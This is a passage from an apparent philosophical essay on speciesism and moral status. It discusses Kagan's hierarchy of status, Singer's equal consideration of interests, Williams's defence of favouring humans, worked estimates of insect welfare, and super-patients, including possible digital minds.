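She also denies that these capacities would lead to a hierarchy among humans. Everyone who reaches a minimum level could be entitled to the same higher weight, however far they exceed it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it "suspiciously self-serving" to place humans just above the one threshold that matters and to deny that any being could cross a higher one.

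Even if such a threshold is justified, it doesn't support giving weight to species alone. Jaquet (2024), in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, relies on the principle that a feature can justify discriminating only on the basis of that same feature. If responsibility is what matters, we should favor responsible beings, whatever their species. Species may be a convenient sign of responsibility, much as age is of the maturity needed to vote, and that may justify using it as a rule of thumb in law. But it gives us no reason to follow the rule when we already know whether a being is responsible, as with McMahan's dog or the teacher from Mars.

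In Steinbock's most effective example, a Catholic charity feeds hungry Catholics before other hungry people. Most of us would allow this, but we would admire the charity more if it fed all children in the order they arrived. We would not admire a charity that fed children and dogs in the order they arrived. So feeding children before dogs seems to be more than a permissible way of looking after our own. It isn't mere affection either, since Steinbock might love her dog more than a child she doesn't know and still feel guilty for feeding the dog first.

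She grants that guilt can mislead, as when Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery. A more serious problem is that a starving child usually has far more to lose than a starving dog, so equal consideration also favors the child. To test whether being human carries extra weight, we have to imagine a child and a dog in equal pain, with no lasting harm to either and nobody else affected. Many people would still help the child, but probably with less confidence.

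Steinbock doubts that we can value human lives more than animal lives, as Singer allows, while giving human and animal suffering equal weight. She argues that suffering stops people from using the capacities that make their lives valuable. A migraine that ruins a student's exam does this, but the ruined exam is a loss in addition to the pain. That loss belongs in the change in welfare, $\Delta w$, and isn't a reason to give the pain itself more weight.

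### Is a species weight mere prejudice?

Kagan taught Singer's work and long found the charge of speciesism compelling. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism* (2015), he argues that Singer failed to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice. Kagan himself leans toward a view based on personhood, and he defends giving extra weight to being human mainly to show that the idea deserves serious consideration.

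Kagan's argument depends on what a prejudice is. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* explains that he thinks people are prejudiced if they hold a view on evidence they would normally consider inadequate. Racists typically make claims about intelligence or character and cling to them despite the evidence. A speciesist need not make any factual claim. She may find it intuitive that human suffering counts for more, and if she also trusts her intuitions on other moral questions, she is holding this view to her usual standard of evidence.

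Kagan adds that Singer relies on intuition too. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, quotes Kagan as saying that it would be hard to find any other support for drawing a moral line between sentient and non-sentient beings. If Singer can draw that line by intuition, the speciesist can draw hers around humans. Singer has a partial answer. If a stone can't fare well or badly, leaving it out discounts no interest, whereas a species weight discounts interests that a pig has. This answer is weaker for plants, since someone might think a tree can flourish without feeling anything.

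Hopster objects that a racist could also say that it matters whether the one in pain is a white man. If the racist makes no false claims about intelligence and reports only an intuition, which he treats like all his others, then he isn't prejudiced on Kagan's definition. This strange result suggests that the definition is too narrow. Even if the definition were correct, it would clear the speciesist only of a fault in how she formed her belief, and the belief could still be false.

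Samuel Director reaches Kagan's conclusion by a different argument in *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*. He counts a belief as prejudiced if the believer is irrational, ignores relevant evidence and has bad motives. He lists more than twenty philosophers whose views are speciesist or imply speciesism, and argues that at least some of them are as rational, informed and sincere as their opponents. An opponent who accepts this can't consistently call them prejudiced. This is a fair point about how to treat opponents, but clever and sincere people can share a bias, especially when everyone in the discussion belongs to the group that benefits from it. Director doesn't claim that speciesism is true.

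According to Jaquet, Singer replies in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016) that speciesism is wrong because it violates equal consideration of interests. He says his complaint was never about how speciesists form their beliefs.

Kagan had also attacked that principle by asking what makes two interests "like". If they are alike whenever they make the same difference to well-being, the principle seems to have exceptions. For example, if an innocent prisoner and one guilty of a terrible crime are equally miserable, many people think the innocent prisoner's misery matters more. If interests are alike only when they are the same in *every* morally relevant way, the principle avoids such exceptions but doesn't work against speciesists, who think that being human is one of the relevant ways.

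Singer chooses the first meaning and says we can justify punishing the guilty because it deters crime. Jaquet thinks this misses the point, because Kagan was asking whether deserved misery matters less in itself. He also thinks Singer argues in a circle by assuming that all equal interests deserve equal weight, which speciesists deny by definition. Singer does try to derive this principle from human equality, but equal consideration of *human* interests would explain human equality just as well.

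Jaquet is a utilitarian and suspects that Singer's principle is true, but he proposes a different argument for people who doubt it. His principle is that we should give equal weight to the equal interests of beings that differ only in merely biological ways, meaning ways that imply nothing about their minds. Skin color, sex, the shape of one's feet and species membership are all merely biological. The principle does not concern guilt, so it is compatible with the idea that innocent suffering matters more. It is also compatible with parents' special duties, because these seem to come from raising a child. A father who favored his biological daughter over his adopted one merely because of her genes would be acting wrongly.

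This is a better argument than Singer's, but Jaquet's own criticism of Singer partly applies to it. A speciesist can say that merely biological differences don't matter *among humans*, which explains our judgments about skin color and sex equally well. The teacher from Mars is therefore more important than the examples about people. He isn't human, and most readers still think his body makes no difference to how much he counts. A speciesist who agrees with them has no obvious reason to keep the narrower principle.

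### Choosing a weight to get the right answer

People who want a species weight usually already know which side they want to win, and they need a number large enough to make it win. Nobody arrives at a weight of ten by studying humans. On the earlier estimate, insects have the welfare capacity of ten trillion humans, so $s$ must be above 1,250 to put the world's eight billion people ahead. A person's one-minute headache would then outweigh almost 21 hours of equally intense pain in a dog. If the average insect had a welfare range of 0.002, the median estimate for silkworms, $s$ would have to exceed 2.5 million, and the same headache would outweigh nearly five years of the dog's pain.

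Someone who raised the weight on human interests after each new estimate, to keep humans first, would be using it to record a conclusion she already held. If someone asked her why humans should come first, she could say only that their interests have enough weight to put them first. No finite weight could guarantee that result, because there could always be more insects, or a super-beneficiary that gains more. An infinite weight would guarantee it, but it would also rank the mildest human itch above any amount of animal agony.

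Defenders can reply that moral philosophers fit principles to judgments all the time. In the method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, we adjust our principles and our judgments about cases until they agree. Singer does something similar when he starts from the conviction that all humans are equal and looks for a principle to explain it. Every explanation also has to stop somewhere, and "because she is human" may be no worse a stopping point than "because she can suffer".

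This defends the method but not the species weight. Someone who is certain that humans should come first still has to work out which principle is wrong and how to correct it. A correction is more credible if it also gives plausible answers in cases nobody had in mind when they proposed it. McMahan makes a similar demand of Kagan's personhood view, saying it would be arbitrary to draw a category narrowly just to avoid the problems a broader one creates.

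The species weight does badly by this standard. It fits most people's judgments about the woman with a chimpanzee's abilities but conflicts with their judgments about the Martian teacher and the dog that becomes a person. A defender can keep it by insisting that the teacher's pain counts at most a tenth as much as his pupils' pain. If she can't believe that, she needs to base the weight on a feature that the teacher shares with us and a pig lacks. The obvious candidates are mental capacities, but the woman may lack those too.

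## Can higher mental capacities justify counting humans for more?

The teacher from Mars can plan a lesson, keep a promise and dread the next school day. As far as anyone knows, a pig can do none of these things. If such abilities raise a being's moral status, the teacher counts for as much as his pupils and the pig counts for less, whatever their species. Kagan defends a view of this kind in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* and develops it at length in his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He uses "person" for any being with advanced mental abilities, human or not.

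Kagan calls the rival view unitarianism. It holds that all beings with moral standing have the same moral status, so the status weight $s$ is 1 for everyone. Singer is a unitarian, but unitarians need not be utilitarians. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill an innocent person to save five others could also think it wrong to kill one rabbit to save five.

### Why status might come in degrees

The argument for hierarchy has two premises. The first is that some beings have the features that underlie moral standing to a greater extent than others, or in a more developed form. The second is that, unless something prevents it, we should expect a being with more of these features to count for more. If both premises are true, people have a higher status than dogs, and dogs have a higher status than fish.

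According to *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* (Ouyang, 2024), Kagan thinks a being has moral standing if it can feel pleasure and pain or if it has agency, which means having preferences, however simple, about how its life goes.

Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, doubt that agency without feeling is enough for moral standing. Kagan describes a desire as a disposition to act in ways that, given one's beliefs, tend to bring something about. A thermostat set to 20 degrees seems to fit that description, yet nobody wrongs a thermostat by switching it off. Kagan told them that real desires may require more complex behavior, but they aren't convinced that anyone can draw that line in a principled way. If feeling alone gives a being standing, a talent for planning isn't more of what gives it standing, and the argument gives no reason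 to count planners for more.

A unitarian can also agree that feeling comes in degrees. A being with richer feelings can gain and lose more, but the change in welfare, $\Delta w$, already includes that difference. She can therefore say that status does not vary with how richly a being feels.

Kagan also appeals to a case in which a person and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, and he judges that relieving the person's is more important. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, agrees, but for a different reason. People with toothache work badly and are poor company, so the person probably has more welfare at stake than the mouse.

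Lloyd proposes a cleaner test. A man who is walking, doing nothing in particular, stubs his toe, and so does a dog. The pains are equal, come without warning and fade quickly, and both forget them at once. Lloyd sees no reason to favor the man, and would help the dog first if its pain were slightly worse. Kagan agreed at first. He later told Lloyd that he was inclined to think the human pain counted for more, though he felt this less strongly than he did about the toothache.

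The stubbed-toe case can't refute every hierarchical view, because status might matter only for serious harms. But if Kagan's judgment weakens as Lloyd removes the pain's side effects, those side effects probably explain a good part of the judgment.

### Should we be feeding the mice?

Kagan's main argument against unitarianism concerns fairness. Philosophers who care about how welfare is distributed, as well as how much there is, mostly accept one of four principles:

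- *Egalitarianism*: it is bad in itself if some fare worse than others.
- *Prioritarianism*: a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.
- *Sufficientarianism*: everyone should have enough.
- *Desertism*: everyone should fare as well as they deserve.

Even a contented mouse presumably has far less welfare than most people. If mice have the same status as people, each principle seems to imply that we should direct vast resources to mice. Kagan finds this absurd. He doesn't want to give up all four principles, so he rejects the claim that mice and people have equal status.

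Brouwer and van der Deijl trace the argument to a 1996 article by McMahan and to *Of Mice and Men* (2005), in which the philosopher Peter Vallentyne asks whether egalitarians can extend their concern to animals. If everyone, including mice, should have equal welfare, an ordinary mouse has a stronger claim to resources than almost any human.

The effect can be large. Suppose a person has 100 units of welfare and a mouse has 1, and a prioritarian takes the square root of each one's welfare before adding. One more unit raises the total by about 0.05 if it goes to the person and about 0.41 if it goes to the mouse, so the mouse comes first unless the person would gain more than eight times as much. If we give the mouse a status of one tenth and multiply its contribution to the total by that, its extra unit adds only 0.041, and the person comes narrowly first.

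The most direct reply is that nobody can do much for a mouse. Brouwer and van der Deijl compare spending ten dollars on a malaria net for a person or on expensive cheese for a mouse. In the invented example, a net that gives the person 20 units adds 0.95 to the total, and cheese that gives the mouse 0.1 units adds 0.05. They point out that the cheese might disturb the mouse's habitat and that making mice safer could harm other animals. They concede that the reply may not work for sufficientarians, who may give priority to whoever lacks enough, even when the gain is small.

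This makes the problem much less urgent, but Kagan could ask what we should do if someone invented a cheap way to make every wild mouse happier. He objects to the cost, but he also doesn't believe that the gap between mice and people is an injustice that anyone ought to correct.

An egalitarian could agree with him and still reject hierarchy by saying that a mouse with a good life for a mouse isn't badly off in the relevant sense. But this reply depends on what "for a mouse" means. If it means "for a being with a mouse's abilities", then a woman who has had a chimpanzee's abilities since birth isn't badly off either, as long as her life goes well for someone with those abilities. If it means "for a member of its species", she is badly off, but the theory then depends on species membership again.

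The intuition that we shouldn't spend our money on mice may also be biased. Ouyang compares humans with the emperors of ancient China, who would have found it absurd to give most of what they had to ordinary people. Power tends to make people confuse what is right with what suits them, and humans have far more power over mice than any emperor had over his subjects. Mice can't petition or revolt, so nothing forces humans to reconsider. Ouyang also notes that Sebo objects to Kagan's whole method because he thinks intuition should play a smaller role in moral reasoning.

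Ouyang adds that a biased intuition can still be true. One way to test the intuition is to remove human interests from the case. Suppose a park warden can improve the lives of her elephants or of her mice, and the elephants are already much better off. If it still seems absurd for her to spend almost everything on the mice, the bias of the powerful can't fully explain the intuition.

Brouwer and van der Deijl find it odd that Kagan objects to a theory for demanding too much. In his first book, *The Limits of Morality*, he argued that ordinary morality demands too little, and that people who fall short should change their lives rather than deny the failure.

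### What a status weight does to the sum

Kagan doesn't propose any numbers, and he says that his book raises far more questions than it answers. But the effect of a status weight on the insect calculation is easy to work out. If each of the $10^{19}$ insects has one millionth of a human's capacity for welfare, the least that Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong assume, and a status of one thousandth, the total is

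$$10^{19} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{10}$$

or ten billion human equivalents, which is still more than the number of people alive.

| Status of an insect (a person is 1) | Insects in human equivalents | Compared with eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 trillion | 1,250 times as many |
| 0.1 | 1 trillion | 125 times as many |
| 0.001 | 10 billion | 1.25 times as many |
| 0.0001 | 1 billion | one eighth as many |

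Humans and insects count equally in total when an insect's status is 1/1,250. Below that, humans count for more if the other figures don't change. At a status of 1/10,000, the totals would be equal again if there were eight times as many insects, or if each insect had eight times the assumed capacity. Even that capacity would be far below Rethink Priorities' median for silkworms.

The same thing happens in the trolley case. If ants have a status of one thousandth, each of the ten million has to lose the equivalent of about 35 hours of good human life to outweigh the stranger, instead of about two minutes, or there have to be ten billion ants. Giving humans any finite extra weight raises the threshold at which the ants outweigh the stranger but doesn't remove it. A hierarchy theorist could lower the ants' status again whenever they would outweigh the stranger, but then she would be choosing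 the weight to get the answer she wants, just like someone who gives extra weight to species alone.

Status weights also excuse people's treatment of animals less than one might expect. Kagan calls that treatment "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions" and worries that readers will take his view as a defense of it. Suppose hens have a status of one tenth. For the hypothetical hen who moves from a cage to a barn, a year's gain would then count as 0.0025 years of healthy human life (about 22 hours) instead of 0.025. At 25 cents a hen, the barn charity would do as much good per dollar as the charity that saves a child, instead of ten times as much.

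### Counting the same capacities twice

A woman's memory, foresight and emotional depth allow her to lose far more than an ant can. If these capacities also raise her status, they count twice, once in the difference in welfare ($\Delta w$) and again in status ($s$). Brouwer and van der Deijl find this double counting unfair and unnecessary, because the difference in welfare already favors her.

Giving humans higher status can change the result enormously. If status were exactly proportional to capacity for welfare, an insect with a millionth of a human's capacity would have a millionth of a human's status. Multiplying the two gives a trillionth, so all the world's insects together would count for as much as ten million people. Humans would then outweigh insects by 800 to 1, whereas insects would outweigh humans by 1,250 to 1 if status were equal.

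Counting a fact twice is sometimes right. An insurer should count speed twice because it makes a car crash both more likely and worse. But the insurer can show that there are two effects. Kagan needs to show that higher capacities make each unit of welfare matter more, in addition to giving a being more units to lose.

Brouwer and van der Deijl describe a case in which only the extra weight could make a difference. A villain forces someone to divide a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal, both of whom will forget it immediately afterwards. Brouwer and van der Deijl ask why it should matter that the human can appreciate fine art. It is hard to think of an answer, and the case supports Lloyd's verdict about the stubbed toes.

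The problem gets worse if we also accept McMahan's discount for weak psychological connection to one's own future. That connection depends on memory and foresight too, so we would be counting largely the same mental differences three times. On the earlier figures, giving pigs a status of one half raises the number needed to outweigh the stranger from eight to sixteen. Adding McMahan's discount raises it to seventy.

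### Super-patients

On the argument for hierarchy, dogs count for less than people because their minds are less developed. By the same reasoning, a being whose mind is far more developed than ours should count for more than we do. Shulman and Bostrom call such a being a super-patient. Unlike a super-beneficiary, a super-patient takes priority over a human even when it has no more at stake. Agar's post-persons would be super-patients.

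Suppose an insect has one thousandth of a human's moral status, and some future mind has a thousand times a human's. If that mind and a human have equally painful headaches, one minute of its headache outweighs more than sixteen hours of the human's. If it is also a super-beneficiary that gains a thousand times as much from some resource as a human would, its claim to that resource is a million times as strong as the human's.

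Kagan accepts that superior beings are possible, which he finds humbling but not unacceptable. This is consistent, and it matters for anyone who hopes hierarchy will keep humans first, because the same multiplier that makes an ant's pain count for little would make ours count for little beside a super-patient's. Under unitarianism, large numbers of ants or a super-beneficiary can outweigh us, but no being's pain can count for more than equal human pain.

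### Severely impaired humans

A theory that ranks beings by their abilities also ranks some humans below others. A woman with a chimpanzee's abilities would have roughly a chimpanzee's status. If rights also depend on abilities, taking her organs without consent to save other people would be easier to justify than taking a typical adult's. Lloyd reports that McMahan defends a version of this view and thinks it is worth accepting despite this result, though most people would disagree.

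Kagan tries to soften the result with what he calls modal personhood, the fact that someone who isn't a person could have been one. He thinks this fact raises a being's status, and raises it more the more easily the being could have been a person. A man who lost most of his mental abilities in a car crash would still have them if he had left home a minute later. A woman with a genetic condition could have developed typical abilities if her genes had been slightly different, assuming she would still have been the same individual, which some philosophers deny. A dog could have been a person only if the world had been very different, so it gains almost no status this way.

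Kagan treats potential in a similar way. A newborn baby can't make plans, but she will probably be able to one day, and this raises her status now. Neither potential nor modal personhood gives standing to something that feels and wants nothing. He thinks that on reflection we should accept that some impaired humans count for less than typical ones, even taking modal personhood into account.

Lloyd argues that every view on which humans outrank animals faces a dilemma. If status depends on a being's actual abilities, some humans have the same status as animals. If it depends on something else that gives those humans a higher status, that feature will have so little to do with what they are actually like that it's hard to see why it matters.

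The best explanation Lloyd can find for why modal personhood matters is that it seems wrong for bad luck to deprive somebody of most of her moral status. But how narrowly a person missed something is a poor guide to how unfair her situation is. Suppose two children grow up equally poor, one because her parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before she was born, and the other because her family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, yet she has no stronger claim to help.

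Lloyd also imagines a treatment that makes puppies more intelligent. Nearly every puppy gets it, but Rover misses out because of a mix-up at the vet's. If modal capacities raise moral status, Rover has a higher status than an identical dog in a world without the treatment, because he could so easily have been a "superdog". His pain would then count for more because of what vets have done for other dogs, which is hard to believe. It would be even stranger if modal status were all or nothing, because at some point treating one more puppy would suddenly raise the status of every dog that had missed out.

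Luck also doesn't explain why facts about what a being could have been only ever raise its status. A dog given human abilities by a genetic fluke could very easily have been an ordinary dog, but Kagan doesn't lower his status for that. Lloyd agrees about the dog, but if bad luck can't take away much of a being's status, it is unclear why good luck can add so much.

Unitarianism avoids the dilemma because it counts equal pains equally, whether a professor, the impaired woman or a chimpanzee feels them. One unwelcome result is that infants born without a cerebrum have no moral standing, because they can't feel anything. Another is that if typical adults usually have more welfare at stake than impaired ones, a utilitarian should often help the typical adults first. Lloyd finds this second result much easier to accept than the claim that an impaired person's pain counts for less even when it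 is just as bad. That seems right about pain, though it may be little comfort to an impaired person when only one of two people can live. Unitarianism also protects the woman by giving the chimpanzee's interests the same weight as hers, which won't satisfy anyone who is certain that she matters more than a chimpanzee.

### Ordinary differences between people

Typical adults differ in their abilities too. If status tracks ability exactly, a man with a bad memory counts for slightly less than an otherwise similar man with a good one. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. He first replies that such differences are trivial compared with the gap between a person and a fly, so we can ignore them in practice. This mostly satisfies him, but he knows many people will reject even a tiny difference in status.

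He therefore suggests practical realism, the idea that we should judge moral rules by how well they would work for people with our actual knowledge and motivation. A rule against harming the innocent can be the best rule for us even if it occasionally forbids the best act, because people who tried to calculate each case would often get it wrong. Similarly, nobody could reliably sort animals into a hundred ranks. Kagan guesses that the best rules would have about half a dozen levels at most, and he offers this division as an illustration:

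| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Persons | Typical human adults |
| Most intelligent animals | Dolphins, whales, great apes, squid |
| Highly intelligent animals | Dogs, pigs, parrots |
| Midlevel animals | Rabbits, cows, squirrels |
| Lower animals | Fish, reptiles, most birds |
| Lowest animals | Insects, spiders |

With so few levels, all typical adult humans would almost certainly share one. We would normally assign animals to levels by species, with exceptions for unmistakable cases. A dog that somehow became able to discuss its plans for next summer, for example, would move up to the level of persons. Kagan is less sure about moving some severely impaired humans down, because people judge such cases badly and may be unable to bring themselves to treat an impaired human like an animal. The best rules might therefore leave all but the most extreme cases at the top level.

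Ouyang explains that on this view typical adults really are equal, and we aren't merely pretending. But that makes the number of levels depend on the minds of those who use them. Ouyang imagines an alien who can tell 100,000 levels apart and who places two men, Peter and Luka, at 1.1 and 1. A doctor can save only one of them. Before weighting, Peter's remaining life contains 1 unit of value and Luka's contains 1.05. Under the human system the two men have equal status, so she should save Luka, whose remaining life contains more value. Under the alien's system Peter's life comes to 1.1 and Luka's to 1.05, so she should save Peter. These verdicts conflict, yet both are correct if both systems are true.

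An impartial ranking of outcomes has to be the same for every evaluator, but here the human and the alien rank the same two deaths differently. Someone who judges rules by their results might not be troubled by this, since a hospital with better tests can sensibly use finer categories to decide whom to treat first, and the alien can agree that a human doctor should follow human rules. But this defends the rules as advice for particular agents, not as an impartial ranking of outcomes.

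Equality among people would also depend on our inability to measure each other's mental capacities precisely. If psychologists learned to do so, and people could follow finer rules, the man with the bad memory might lose his equal status. Kagan could answer that people would never be willing to rank their neighbors this way. That may be true, but most people who believe in human equality don't think it depends on that unwillingness.

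### Could status stop rising at personhood?

A simpler way to make typical adults equal is to let moral status rise with mental capacity among animals, then stop rising at the human level. Shulman and Bostrom note that some philosophers hold that humans have a "full moral status" that nothing can exceed. Kagan objects that it is hard to see why small differences in capacity should matter everywhere except in the human range. Setting the limit there also favors humans, so our choice of it may be biased.

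The best defense starts from a person's ability to understand a proposal and refuse it. If a surgeon wants a man's kidney, she has to ask him, and his refusal settles the matter whether he is a professor or left school at fourteen. John Rawls compared having this kind of property to being inside a circle, where some points are closer to the center than others but all are equally inside. On this view, rights protect each person's authority over his own life, and a being a thousand times as intelligent would have the same authority over its own.

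This gives the threshold a purpose other than favoring humans, and the Martian teacher and the talking retriever both pass it. It also answers Kagan's objection, because differences in mental capacity don't matter among beings that can give or refuse consent, however high their capacities.

The ability to consent develops gradually, however. A four-year-old can firmly refuse her medicine, and her parents may still make her take it. Wherever we draw the line, some individuals just below it will be very similar to some just above it. A man with advanced dementia may also fall below it, so a defender still needs modal personhood, or something like it, to protect him. We also can't rule out a higher threshold. A dog has no idea what it means to make a promise, and humans may be just as unable to imagine a further ability that would matter as much. This should make us less confident that we are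 at the top, though it isn't evidence that such an ability exists.

The defense also explains rights much better than it explains the weight of pain. If a man has authority over his own body, a surgeon must ask before she takes his kidney, but it doesn't follow that his toothache is worse than a dog's. Someone who accepts the threshold could therefore count all equal pains equally. Enough suffering ants would then outweigh a suffering human, unless his rights limit what we may do for the sake of a larger total.

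If there is no higher threshold, there can be no super-patients. But a digital mind that could give and refuse consent would have the same status as a human. If it were also a super-beneficiary, it would have far more to lose than the human. A bystander who could save only one of them from a trolley could not cite the human's status as a reason to save the human instead.

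## May humans side with humans without claiming impartiality?

The bystander could instead justify saving the human over the super-beneficiary by saying that the human is one of us. A mother who pulls her own son out of a river before a stranger's son doesn't have to think that her boy matters more. She would expect the other boy's mother to save her own son first. Philosophers call this partiality, giving extra weight to those to whom one has a special relation without claiming that they matter more in themselves. If humans may be partial to humans, they can put humans first without a species weight, a ranking of minds, or a pretense of impartiality.

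The best-known defense of siding with our own species is an essay by the English philosopher Bernard Williams, *The Human Prejudice* (2006).

### Important to whom?

Williams rejects the idea that humans have a place on some cosmic scale of importance. Renaissance writers who celebrated human beings and Martin Luther, who thought them wretchedly fallen, agreed that God took a great interest in them. Bertrand Russell, who dwelt on how tiny the Earth is, seemed to think we rank very low on that scale. Williams argues that if there is no cosmic point of view, human lives can't pass or fail a test of cosmic importance. He thinks they are still important from our own point of view, and finds it unsurprising that humans care especially about humans.

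This lets him answer people who think that favoring humans means claiming they are more important without qualification. We need only claim that they are more important to us.

Other critics complain that "it's a human being" is no more of a reason than "he's white". Williams replies that we do treat it as a reason, and that it doesn't seem to need support from another one. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help for that reason alone. We could try to support it with language and culture, but he asks what those have to do with eating other animals and not each other. If we say it is simply better that culture should flourish than that insects should, we are relying on cosmic importance again. If we say only that we care more about culture, that is true, but it just expresses again the preference we were trying to justify. He makes the same point about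 the mental powers Singer cites to explain why killing a person is usually worse than killing another animal.

In notes for his students, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, the philosopher Ned Hettinger asks why a critic of human privilege would need a cosmic point of view. Someone who thinks that humans don't matter more is also judging from a human point of view. If she values complex cultures, she can value them in animals too, so she is giving a reason in a way that "because it is human" does not. Hettinger seems right, and his point limits what Williams has shown. Humans can adopt either loyalty to humans or equal consideration of interests, and the lack of a cosmic point of view doesn't favor either.

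Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, read the burning building differently. They change the case so that the people inside are permanently unconscious. We would then feel much less need to mobilize every resource, from which they conclude that we were moved by the assumption that the victims were persons, with abilities such as self-consciousness. But a father would also risk less for a permanently unconscious son, because there is so little left to save him for, and this wouldn't show that he had never been partial to his son. A fairer test would put the woman with a chimpanzee's abilities on one floor and a chimpanzee on another. Neither is a person in this sense, and they have about as much to lose as each other. Most people would surely go to the woman first, which suggests that a victim's being human moves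 us in its own right, whether or not it should.

### The observer who feels everything

Utilitarians often explain impartiality by imagining an observer who knows everything and takes no side. In the simplest version, which Williams discusses, the observer is against suffering and takes on all of it equally. Our own sympathies are then a biased sample of his, and we would act better if his view guided us.

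Williams asks us to imagine someone who felt every creature's suffering as vividly as her own, even for a few seconds. He thinks this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone really guided by it would annihilate the planet if she could. He concludes that our failure to care equally about all suffering is "a condition of our existence and our sanity", not a prejudice.

Williams also points out that other animals cause much of the suffering the observer would see, so we would apparently have to police nature. He finds this crazy. Utilitarians reply that we have better uses for our time, but he suspects they are rationalizing a more basic reaction. McMahan doesn't share that reaction. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes a newspaper essay in which McMahan says he is inclined to think we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species.

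Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu object that Williams's observer counts only suffering. Singer says, correctly, that he has never held that we should minimize suffering and ignore happiness. An observer who took in both would want to destroy the planet only if the bad outweighed the good, and Singer thinks only an extreme pessimist would assume that it does. But that assumption takes less pessimism once small animals count. If most young insects can feel and die slowly, the observer might well find more pain than pleasure.

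Grau thinks Williams chose the simplest version because his point applies to every version. An observer at all like us would be in such torment that the world's pleasures would be little consolation. Grau compares this to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would torture one child to death to make everyone happy, and Alyosha says no.

Nobody has to feel a pain to rank it. A nurse deciding which patient gets the morphine doesn't need to be in agony, and would probably decide worse if she were. A man under torture may long to die, but that is poor evidence that the rest of his life isn't worth living. Likewise, if an observer overwhelmed by pain would blow up the world, that is a reason to distrust his judgment. We can also compare gains and losses without imagining such an observer.

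Williams's point works better as a claim about motives. Nobody could live with equal feeling for everything that suffers, so people who try to extend their concern have to start from their existing attachments. Savulescu answers that Singer manages to care about all suffering, in an imperfect human way. Grau replies that recognizing a duty to care equally is nothing like being deeply affected by everyone's suffering. That is true, but an impartial ranking requires only that we recognize the duty.

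### Which side are you on?

Williams ends by imagining visitors from space. If they are hostile, he thinks, the case is easy and we try to defend ourselves. So he makes them benevolent. In one version, their faces seem to seethe with worms and they want to live rather closely with us. In another, they look quite pleasant and are far better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that strong attachment to one's own species or culture causes instability, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

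Humans would divide into collaborators and resisters, and the resisters would organize under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams thinks they would be appealing to an ethical idea we already have, loyalty to one's species. We rarely spell it out because no other animal can make the same appeal for its own kind.

Suppose the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history, conclude that things will never get better in this part of the universe until we are removed. Someone who accepts only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree with them. Williams doesn't see how she could be sure that any reluctance she felt wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. At this point, he writes, there seems to be only one question left: "Which side are you on?"

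Grau quotes Singer as answering, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge could find no alternative to removing us. But if there really were none, and our staying would lead to far greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should overcome the tribal instinct and accept the verdict. Savulescu says self-interest can justify resistance even when morality doesn't, much as a soldier might have most reason to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether resistance could be *morally* justified. Savulescu concedes that we might have reason to save or create "such vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line.

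Another answer doesn't depend on loyalty to our species. If the aliens plan to kill us, anyone who believes in a right to life can object, and she would object just as strongly if humans planned to kill a peaceful alien species for the greater good. The story therefore mixes two reasons for resisting, loyalty to our species and the right to life.

To see what loyalty adds, we need a case without violence. Suppose asteroids are heading for Earth and for an inhabited alien planet. A human engineer on a distant station controls the only rocket that could stop either of them, and both planets helped to pay for it. There are more aliens than humans and their lives are better, so an impartial ranking favors saving them. If the engineer may save Earth anyway, the explanation must lie in her relation to the people on it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think that in a choice like this we could plausibly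 save humanity, "at least up to a point", even if the alien civilization were objectively more valuable. This is a concession from Savulescu, whose earlier reply to Williams was the most detailed attack on the human prejudice.

### Loyalty to a species and loyalty to a race

Williams compares the resisters to a people, such as the Basques, defending its identity against a group that wants to absorb it. His critics think such comparisons show what is wrong with his view, because white supremacists also talk about loyalty to their own.

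He answers that the two attitudes have different structures. Racists have seldom treated "he's black" as a sufficient reason. They either discriminated without giving a reason or, when someone demanded one, made false claims about intelligence and character. People who favor humans say so openly and don't seem to need such claims. Savulescu replies that this difference is an accident of history, since a racist could also treat race as a basic reason.

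Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu explain the accident by noting that, as far as we know, only the beings favored by the claim "she is human" can understand it. Pigs can't ask us to justify ourselves, as Black people could ask white people to. This explanation is persuasive. If pigs could ask, humans would probably have produced some bad excuses by now, and a few people have done so anyway, for instance by claiming that only humans have souls. Williams himself admits that favoring humans could still be a prejudice despite the difference in structure. Grau takes him to mean only that the attitude goes deeper than racism does, and that attempts to justify it fail in a different way.

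Williams also contrasts prejudice between races with our treatment of animals. He says a white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because black people can speak for themselves. About animals, Williams says, that is the only question there could be, so humans will always act as their trustees. The difference is real, but it may count against loyalty to our own species. A trustee who manages an orphan's money may not spend it on her own children, and the rule is strict because the orphan cannot object. If we are trustees for animals, we may have less room for favoritism than two groups of people who can bargain with each other.

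This dispute reflects a more general one about reasons. Savulescu thinks we have a reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, whatever we happen to care about. Williams thought that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motives could lead her to do it. Savulescu objects that parents who didn't care about their children would then have no reason to care about them. Grau answers that deliberation, helped by imagination, can lead people to care about new things. He adds that if some reasons do hold whatever we care about, one of them could be a reason for humans to care about humanity. So even if Savulescu is right about reasons in general, he still has to show that humans have no such reason.

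### What "human" means

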